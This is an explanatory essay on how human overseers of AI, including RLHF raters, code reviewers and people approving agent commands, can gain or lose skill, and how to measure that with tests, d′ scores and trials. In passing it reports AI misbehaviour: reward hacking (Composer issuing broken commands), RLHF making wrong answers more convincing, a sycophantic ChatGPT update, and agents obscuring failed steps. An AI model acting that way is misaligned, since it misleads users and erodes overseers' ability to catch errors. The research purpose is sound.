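# Designing AI oversight work so that human overseers become more competent over time

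## What AI overseers do and why their skill can rise or fall

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm, for instance by correcting an output, halting a process or passing a case to someone else. In one of the paper's examples, software marks possible bleeding on head scans, radiologists read the marked scans, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An overseer is anyone who checks, rates, corrects or approves what an AI system produces or does.

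Oversight only works if the overseer can recognise a mistake, and doing the job changes that ability. Checking a thousand outputs might make someone better at spotting mistakes, or leave them so out of practice at the underlying task that they approve mistakes they would once have caught. Which happens depends partly on how employers and software designers arrange the work. Most of the evidence about how to arrange it well comes from related fields such as tutoring, code review, medicine and aviation.

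### Three kinds of oversight work

Some overseers rate answers that developers then use in training, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Raters, often crowdworkers or contractors, then compare pairs of the model's outputs, and their choices train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

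Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, give a good picture of what a rater faces. At Google DeepMind they had 475 people fact-check sentences written by the company's Gemini model. Each rater searched the web and labelled the sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, among other options. Their verdicts were right 75.1% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine managed 87.7%, so these people were on average worse at the job than a machine. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, the people beat it, 71.3% to 60.5%. (The researchers had screened them for general competence, not for any skill at fact-checking.)

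Other overseers review AI-written code or documents before anyone relies on them. Anthropic (2025), which develops Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One estimated that 70% or more of the job had shifted to reviewing and revising code. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", something a very talented junior might suggest and only an experienced person would recognise as a problem. Lawyers review AI-written documents too. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and raises the question of when that lawyer stops noticing what a contract strategically leaves out.

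Approving an agent's actions is a faster and more repetitive job. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as running commands and editing files, and many agents ask the user's permission along the way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these permission prompts. Because most of the commands are probably harmless, this rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. So the company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more prompts.

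The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the fall within a session probably reflects declining attention rather than lost knowledge, because people don't forget in an afternoon what a destructive command looks like.

### The skills an overseer needs

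Overseers most obviously need to know the subject. The security engineer could reject Claude's proposal because of years spent working on security, which general familiarity with AI could not have replaced.

Overseers also need to know how models fail, because models don't fail the way colleagues do. A language model can write as fluently as ever around an invented source, whereas a person's writing usually gets shakier. Agents can also call tools that don't exist and produce reports that obscure a failed step. An overseer can know about these failures in general and still miss one in a specific case, as when a dentist overlooks a made-up reference in a treatment plan. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on the training of dentists, therefore separates understanding AI conceptually from being able to appraise a specific output against clinical evidence and one's own reasoning.

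Overseers also need judgment about when to look harder, because nobody can check everything. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. The swapped-command experiment suggests that many people have stopped reading the commands they are asked to approve, although giving commands less attention might be sensible if they were nearly always safe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers took other shortcuts, assuming that an agent would do what its plan described and that code that passed its tests was correct.

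Good judgment here requires an accurate sense of one's own limits, which beginners often lack. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 157 first-year medical students who examined virtual patients. Between 95% and 98% of them overestimated how well they had done. Students who misjudge their own work in this way are unlikely to know which of an AI system's conclusions they should check.

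One of these abilities can improve while another declines. A programmer who reviews a model's code all day may become very good at spotting the model's habits while gradually forgetting how to design the system the model is writing. So a claim that oversight makes people better or worse has to specify which skill is changing.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Medical writers now distinguish three ways skill can go wrong. One is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use. In the best-known possible example, experienced endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics had adopted it, though critics dispute the cause.

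Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work from the start. One Anthropic engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool, but now asks the AI what the tool can do and admits to lacking expertise as a result. Tsim and colleagues found no direct evidence of never-skilling in medical trainees, only a plausible mechanism and signs from other fields. Never acquiring a skill isn't always harmful. Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never learned to operate without it, and according to one account that Tsim and colleagues cite, they don't need to. For an overseer, it matters whether the missing skill would have exposed an error.

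Mis-skilling means learning an AI system's mistakes as if they were correct. Tsim and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which medical students saw misleading AI explanations. These students diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. This may not show mis-skilling, because students who err while a bad explanation is on the screen may just be deferring to it, which is automation bias. It becomes mis-skilling when they carry the error over to the next patient. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that mis-skilling can arise at any stage of a career, whenever someone takes in a wrong output without checking it.

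Mis-skilling is probably the hardest of these to notice in oneself, because absorbing an error feels like learning, while losing a skill may make a person feel rusty.

### Why good performance can hide poor learning

Assisted performance is how well someone does a task with the usual AI help, and unaided performance is how well they do it without that help. The same help can raise assisted performance and lower unaided performance, as an account from Anthropic's interviews shows. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works in the process. When Claude goes straight to the fault instead, the repair is quicker but the engineer learns less about the system, which will matter when Claude misdiagnoses a later fault.

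An experiment has to measure performance and learning separately to show the effects on both. Anthropic did this with 52 mostly junior software engineers, who built two features using a programming library that was new to them and then took a quiz. Their work on the features measured how well they performed, and the quiz measured what they had learned. An employer who looks only at finished features would not see how much people learned while building them.

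AI help does not necessarily harm learning. Another engineer in the interviews said that exploring ideas faster with Claude had accelerated their learning. These accounts conflict, and they are all self-assessments.

It is also fair to ask whether unaided performance matters if the AI is always there. One engineer admitted to losing programming skills but wasn't bothered, because the skills could come back and weren't needed now. A colleague worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it, which seems the better answer for an overseer. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. When the AI is wrong, its help is no use, and the overseer has to rely on what they can do alone.

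In mid-2026, there was still little field evidence that people's skills decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found one contested observational study, the precedent of aviation, and some small or correlational findings, and contrasted them with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The worry is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial control rooms. Engineers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but then leave that operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

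Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, but the system has removed operators' chances to practise it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills decay without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may now handle the controls like a novice. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

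Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge. People quickly retrieve what they use often, and they come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked. They mostly don't retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems relied on skills the next generation would never have. Medical writers now call this gap never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling, the decline of skills that experienced workers once had. Bainbridge had already written of "deskilled" workers.

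If a computer is given a job because it makes better decisions than a person can, the person has no good basis for judging those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and the problem is more severe when an AI model is more capable than the people who rate it.

Bainbridge's point about time pressure applies mainly to people approving an AI agent's actions as it works. An operator may have minutes to save a plant, but someone reviewing a contract can take the afternoon. Her point about practice applies to all oversight work. She also noticed that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience handling them, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The same should hold for AI, because as a model makes fewer mistakes, its overseers have fewer to learn from.

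### How weak verdicts can reach the next model

In 1983, a plant operator who lost skill put one plant at risk. An AI overseer who loses skill may also affect the system under review, because developers train on the overseer's verdicts.

The reward model in RLHF shows how errors that raters share can affect training. In the standard formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where *r* is an answer's score and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Random rating errors tend to average out over many comparisons. But if most raters miss the same kind of error, answers containing it get scores that are too high, and collecting more comparisons from the same people won't help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed this argument for raters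 under stress, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, but the algebra doesn't depend on why raters err in the same way, so a shared loss of skill would have the same effect.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend the worry to agents and describe a loop:

1. An agent that rarely needs correction turns its user into a passive monitor, whose attention and skill decline.
2. That user, tired or out of touch with the work, approves quickly, and accepts a rationale because it reads fluently.
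3. The developer treats the approval as evidence of success and uses it in training.
4. Training then favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and plans simplified until they are easy to skim.
5. Outputs like these discourage careful scrutiny, so the user's judgment weakens further and the next round of approvals is worth less.

A company wants correct action that someone has properly examined, but it measures approval. This can happen whenever the two differ, even if no developer intends it. The paper that describes the loop calls it "potential", and the evidence is stronger for some of its links than for others.

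Users' verdicts do enter training. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, trains its code-suggestion model on which suggestions people accept, and that model handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into a training signal and releases a new version of the agent as often as every five hours.

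There is also evidence that training AI models on human approval can increase approval without improving the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found, with the models of the time, that such training made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators without making the models much more accurate. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes probably weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The company withdrew the update within days.

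Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from users. They argue that real users are trying to get something done and are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. For example, Composer at one point deliberately issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded those cases instead of penalising them. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. The company caught both habits and changed the reward. But this argument relies on somebody noticing the problem, so it doesn't cover errors that users can't see.

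The link that closes the loop has the least support. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its users had become worse judges, and an ordinary liking for agreeable answers was enough to explain the result. Establishing the whole loop would require evidence that overseers lose skill, that their verdicts get worse as a result, and that models trained on those verdicts weaken the overseers further.

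Mitchell and colleagues nonetheless state their thesis with little hedging: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper argues from earlier research on automation and proposes remedies, but the thesis seems too strong as a general law. The people who fact-checked Gemini's sentences improved with practice, until AI assistance that had once helped them no longer did. Bainbridge also attributes the loss of skill to too little practice and feedback, and some oversight jobs provide these while others don't. Researchers can therefore test the thesis one element of the work at a time, by changing what overseers do and then measuring what they can do alone.

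## How to measure whether overseers are gaining or losing skill

Employers usually have records of how often their overseers approve, how long they take, and how accurate the finished work is. These measures are easy to collect, but all of them can change without anyone's skill changing.

### Why everyday records don't show learning

An approval rate depends on the work as much as on the reviewer. A careful reviewer should approve more of a coding agent's actions as the agent improves, but a reviewer who has stopped reading will approve them too, so the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users could come from either. Users' growing experience makes the rate even harder to interpret. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users grant the agent more autonomy as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development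 but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on an Anthropic study. Some of these users have presumably learned which commands are harmless, and others may just be tired of the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, so the prompts people still see are a skewed sample of what the agent does.

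Review times are also hard to interpret. A quick verdict can come from an expert or from someone who skims, and a slow one may only reflect caution. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had professional airport screeners inspect some images as they would at work, and others under an instruction to clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Under the stricter rule, the screeners took 11.2 seconds on average to clear a harmless bag, up from 6.8. They stopped more dangerous bags and more harmless ones, but didn't get measurably better at telling the two apart.

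Assisted accuracy measures whether verdicts are right, but it measures the person and the tool together. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask an AI for help only in the second. In the third, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this gap isn't a reliable measure of harm. The more useful finding is that the AI users' speed with help overestimated their later unaided speed by an average of 0.22 puzzles a minute.

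Random assignment keeps differences between people who choose to ask AI for help and those who don't from skewing the comparison. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a fractions experiment in which people with AI solved more of the first twelve problems than a control group and gave up less often. On the last three problems, without AI, they solved fewer than the control group and skipped more. (The researchers excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but some in the AI group may have passed the screening by submitting the AI's answers.) Someone who looked only at the first twelve problems would have wrongly concluded that the AI group had learned more.

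### Testing people without the AI

The obvious way to measure overseers' skill is to take the AI away for a while and test how well they work without it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes what such a test needs, using fact-checking as an example. The test has to exclude the AI tool and any equivalent. The claims have to be new to the person, who might otherwise remember the earlier answers. The test should also come after a delay, such as one or two weeks, to distinguish learning from a short-lived effect.

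The tester must also decide which resources people may use, because a closed-book test measures a different ability from a test with a search engine. For most oversight work, it seems sensible to remove only the AI and leave the documents and ordinary search, since overseers would still have those if they stopped trusting the AI's answer.

Each test case must be adjudicated, meaning that someone has independently settled the correct verdict. If the answer key comes from the AI system that the overseers use, those who have absorbed its mistakes will score well.

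Tests taken months apart also need equally hard cases, because an easier second test would make everyone seem to have learned. Trattner recommends preparing matched sets of cases and varying the order in which people take them, so that the set some people take first is the one others take last.

Even a well-built test needs a comparison group, and the choice of group can change the conclusion. In an invented example from Trattner, some people practise fact-checking with an AI, some practise without one, and some do an unrelated activity. In a later unaided test, they score 70%, 70% and 60% respectively. The AI users learned more than the people who didn't practise, but no more than they would have learned by practising without the AI. If the AI users also score 20 points higher when they have the tool, that gap measures how much the tool helps them now. An excellent tool could produce the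 same gap even if they had learned a great deal.

A small study that finds no significant difference between groups hasn't shown that they are equal. Trattner wants researchers to state in advance how small a difference would count as negligible, and to claim equality only if the whole uncertainty range falls within that limit.

### Separating skill from strictness

A test of overseers' skill needs sound cases as well as faulty ones, and a score that combines the results on both. If the score counted only the errors caught, a reviewer who rejected everything would get full marks.

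The usual score comes from signal detection theory. It supposes that each case gives the overseer some feeling of suspicion, usually weaker for sound work and stronger for faulty work, and that the overseer rejects any case above a personal threshold. Plotted on a graph, the feelings for sound and faulty cases form two overlapping bell curves. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

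d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they reject. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. An overseer who rejects at random has equal rates and a d′ of zero, whether they reject one case in ten or nine in ten. An overseer who becomes stricter raises both rates, but in this model their d′ stays the same.

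Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply the index to verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker. Their example is a simulated organisation that wrongly rejects 5% of sound work, and its figures are illustrative.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | d′ | d′ squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
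| Without the checker | 50.0% | 5% | 0 − (−1.645) | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| With the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 1.348 − (−1.645) | 2.993 | 8.96 |

Squaring d′ lets us separate the people's contribution from the checker's. If the two supply independent evidence, their squared values add, just as the precisions of independent measurements add when pooled. The people account for 2.71 of the total 8.96 and the checker for 6.25. Gan and Gan divide the people's 2.71 into 0.25 that anyone could achieve without specialist training and 2.46 from the team's own expertise.

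The same arithmetic shows how a good checker can hide a loss of skill. If this team lost half its expertise, the share of errors it detects would fall from 50% to about 33% without the checker, but only from 91% to about 87% with it. A manager who saw only the assisted results might not notice the four-point drop.

Measuring d′ well takes a lot of cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error at about 0.25 for this team's d′ and about 0.8 for its square. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 cuts the error on d′ to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and most of the uncertainty comes from them. A test with 100 of each can easily distinguish this team from one that detects 90% of errors unaided, whose squared d′ would be 8.56. It can't detect the 0.37 drop in squared d′ that the simulated team would have after a single period without practice. By the same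 formula, the team would need roughly 3,700 faulty cases and as many sound ones in each of two tests before a drop that small was two standard errors from zero. An employer therefore can't use a single test to tell whether one reviewer has recently become slightly less skilled. It is more realistic to pool results from many reviewers or wait long enough for a larger change.

Separating people's contribution from the checker's relies on their evidence being independent. A reviewer and a checker that both trust the same faulty reference document will make the same mistake. Automation bias can also lead people to defer to the checker instead of adding their own judgment. Gan and Gan suggest scoring the checker alone on the same cases. If it reaches 6.25 by itself but adds only 4 to what people achieve, overlap or deference probably accounts for the difference, although a checker that reports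 only pass or fail also loses some information. Repeating the checker-only test on current work can reveal that the checker has become less reliable, perhaps because the work has changed.

There is also a problem with d′ itself. When the airport screeners became stricter, their hit rate for familiar items rose from 79% to 90% and their false-alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Their average d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, although they had probably lost no ability at all. The formula assumes that both bell curves are equally wide, and in baggage screening the one for dangerous bags is wider, probably because some weapons are much harder to see than others. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second index as well:

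dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here *s* is the width of the curve for sound cases divided by the width of the curve for faulty ones. When *s* is 1, the index equals d′. With *s* set to 0.6, the screeners' score barely changed (2.03 before, 2.08 after), and a second experiment with 124 screeners estimated *s* at about 0.5. The same value may not hold for code review, but errors in code surely vary in difficulty too. An employer that told its reviewers to be more careful could see d′ drop and wrongly conclude that they were losing skill.

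### Building a test from seeded errors

Real errors may be too rare, or too hard to confirm, to fill a test. The tester can then plant them. A seeded error is a known mistake placed in otherwise checked work. (Seeded errors can also serve as a teaching tool.)

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes how hard it is to test reviewers with planted errors. Litvak tested AI systems that review scientific papers, but most of the difficulties would be the same with human reviewers. Working with Claude, Litvak drew up 62 categories of error in experimental psychology and planted 100 errors in ten published papers. The first set was too easy, with the AI systems finding nearly all of it. Deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, produced harder errors. The best system found 71 of the final 100. Every system missed the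 same seven errors, all of which were omissions.

The scorer has to check that the reviewer found the planted error, because rejecting a paper for some other reason isn't a hit. False alarms are harder to score. Litvak's ten papers had uncatalogued flaws of their own, so nobody could tell whether an extra comment was wrong. The systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments, over 500 for the best one, and without a false-alarm rate it's unclear how much of their lead was skill. Testers therefore need to check the underlying work thoroughly before planting errors in it. They must also decide what counts as one case. A bag is either dangerous or safe, but a long code change can contain several faults, and dividing it into separately judged pieces lets them count false alarms.

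A seeded test covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant. Litvak spread errors across the categories without knowing how common each type is in real papers, so a score of 71 doesn't mean a system would catch 71% of natural mistakes. Familiar errors also inflate the score. The airport screeners caught 79% of the prohibited items their training software had shown them but only 58% of new ones, with the same false-alarm rate. A company that trains its reviewers on one set of planted bugs should test them on a different set.

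Overseers may also learn to recognise planted test items. Many airports use software that projects stored images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, and under EU rules screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene. The share was 65% when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. In interviews, screeners mentioned examples such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Code reviewers could probably learn to recognise planted bugs by their style in the same way, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding real bugs.

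### When people know it is a test

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) compared hidden and open testing on the same mammograms in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

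The settings differed in two ways, as the radiologists knew about the second test and half of its cases were cancers. Evans and her colleagues attribute the difference in results to the rarity of cancer in normal work, arguing that people should if anything try harder for apparently real patients. They think the effect is mainly a change in threshold, with people who rarely find anything becoming less willing to flag a doubtful case. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the test, but the increase was not statistically significant. The hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test, but 50 cancers are too few to show whether the radiologists' discrimination differed.

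If people know they are being tested and the test contains many errors, their scores will probably overstate how much they catch at work. The test can still track change over time if every round uses the same conditions, since the overstatement should be similar each time. An employer who wants to know how much people actually catch needs to hide test errors in their regular work at a realistic rate.

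Hidden cases need safeguards. The hospital's radiologists had agreed to take part, the planted cases carried fictitious names, and the researchers kept them out of the official records. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the dangerous command never ran, even when testers approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and most of them still approved the command, so a general awareness of being watched may not help much. Anthropic's article doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't calculate the testers' d′ or tell how much of the fall in refusals during a session came from poorer discrimination and how much from a greater readiness to approve.

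Planting errors can also change the behaviour under study. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) used laboratory experiments to compare a procedure that inserted extra tumour cases with the usual practice of having two people read each scan. The inserted cases shifted people's threshold for flagging a scan, but there was no convincing evidence that they improved d′. If overseers catch more errors in the first month after an employer starts planting them, they may be flagging more readily rather than getting better at recognising errors.

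### The skilling effect and how to isolate it

A good test shows what people can do now, but to find out whether AI help changed their skill, we also need to estimate what the same people could have done without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects for this purpose. Each compares the quality of decisions at the same moment under different histories of help. The table illustrates them with invented percentages of correct verdicts in the sixth month of a trial.

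| Effect | Comparison | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Help all along, against never any help | 80% − 70% = +10 |
| Immediate | Help for the first time now, against never any help | 85% − 70% = +15 |
| Habituation | Help all along, against help for the first time now | 80% − 85% = −5 |
| Skilling | Help until now and then none, against never any help | 62% − 70% = −8 |

The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect. In this example, an ordinary trial would find a ten-point benefit but would not show that the tool helps less once people are used to it, or that they now do worse without it than people who never had it. The opposite pattern, immediate harm followed by positive habituation, would suggest that people need time to learn the tool and should get it in training first. Negative habituation could come from people trusting the tool too much or starting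 to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

A negative skilling effect, which Wang and Baiocchi read as a sign of deskilling, can appear even when nobody has lost skill, because the comparison group keeps practising. If that group improved from 60% to 70% while the AI users stayed around 62%, the effect would be −8 points. For beginners, this would be never-skilling, and only a baseline test taken before anyone got the tool can distinguish it from deskilling. The effect is also measured just after the tool is withdrawn, when people may be annoyed or give up easily, as the higher skip rate in the fractions experiment suggests. Trattner's delayed test would help show how much of the effect lasts.

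To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. A conventional stepped wedge trial introduces a tool to different people at different times until everybody has it. The double version also takes it away at different times. In a trial with five rounds, researchers randomly assign people to ten schedules:

- help in every round
- no help in any round
- help that starts in round two, three, four or five and then continues
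- help from the beginning that stops in round two, three, four or five

In round four, for example, some people work alone for the first time after three rounds with help. The researchers compare them with everyone who has had no help so far, including people due to get it in round five. The difference is the skilling effect for that round. The researchers estimate the immediate effect by making the same comparison for people whose help starts in round four.

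The staggered design needs many people, because each extra round adds two schedules and only some of the participants contribute to any one comparison. A researcher who cares only about the global effect would do better to give half the people help throughout and the other half none. Another common approach is to randomise each decision separately, so that everyone works with the AI on some cases and without it on others. Because everyone gets some help, this approach can't isolate the skilling effect without extra assumptions. It also misestimates the global effect if habits carry over from one case to the next, but in a small trial it can still be more accurate than the staggered design. In simulations of growing automation bias, the staggered design had the smaller overall error only above about 175 participants when the carry-over was strong, and above about 3,700 when it was weak.

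Real trials are mostly smaller than that. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, published between January 2023 and June 2026. The median trial had 89 decision-makers. Only 51 trials (18.6%) dealt with changes in behaviour, although all 274 exposed at least some people to the algorithm more than once. Some of the 51 looked at how the benefit of the algorithm's help changes with use, while others looked for effects after the help was removed, so fewer may have measured anything like a skilling effect. The count is approximate because an AI tool did most of the screening and one researcher corrected its results.

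The design fits AI oversight imperfectly. It assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, but Cursor may release a new version of its agent every few hours. It also assumes that participants don't influence each other, which is doubtful among colleagues who share tips. Randomising whole teams would deal with the second problem but would require more people.

Few employers will want to take a useful tool out of people's daily work for months to measure an effect. Gan and Gan suggest a milder version: test everyone before the tool arrives, introduce it to teams in random order, and remove it only during occasional tests. These tests also measure how fast skill fades, which an employer needs to know to work out how much to hold in reserve. But once every team has the tool, nobody is left who has never used it. An employer who wants a clean comparison has to start testing before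 the rollout and take most of its measurements before the last team joins.

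## Unaided skill after months of working with AI

The field studies published so far offer much weaker evidence than a staggered trial would provide. Most have no comparison group that never had the tool, so they can't isolate the skilling effect. But they cover months or years of real work, which laboratory experiments rarely do.

The best-studied task is colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI tools analyse the video live and draw a box round anything that looks like a growth.

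### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that adopted an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Because the clinics had joined a trial, the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared the doctors' colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from its off days in roughly the next three months. They excluded each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to let people get used to the tool.

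Before the doctors had the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69).

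The patients may have changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to age or sex, and the records give no reason for the examination in 37% of the unaided cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains. The doctors may also have spent less time looking as the clinics got busier, but the researchers had no data on this.

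The results from the days with AI make a change in patients more plausible. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies, no better than before they had it. In randomised trials, such tools raise the detection rate by about 8 points on average. If the patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would be lower on days with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in them did unusually badly on the days without it. That could explain the gap between days with and without AI, but not why doctors with the tool did no better than before, unless they had also become less careful when it was on.

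The decline was also very uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The clinic with the highest initial rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the one with the lowest fell only from 21.7% to 20.9%. The better clinics may have had more skill to lose. The pattern could also be regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, because a clinic that has just had an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three.

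It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy, so they may mostly have been missing small growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of nearly half.

### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the decline was real, lack of practice probably didn't cause it. The doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, not counting any among the first hundred at each clinic, so they still got most of their usual practice. Someone with decades of experience is also unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like.

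It seems more likely that the doctors searched differently. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI left the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when a polyp detector was running. A doctor used to waiting for the detector to mark polyps with a box may search less thoroughly when it is off. This would be a change of habit rather than deskilling in the strict sense, and a reminder might fix it, whereas lost knowledge would need retraining.

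Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation". They say doctors with a reliable detector focus less on scanning and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They don't think this is harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. But the study didn't measure where the doctors' attention went, so it can't show whether they redirected it usefully or were just less attentive. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

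### No lasting change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the two studies don't come from opposing groups. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

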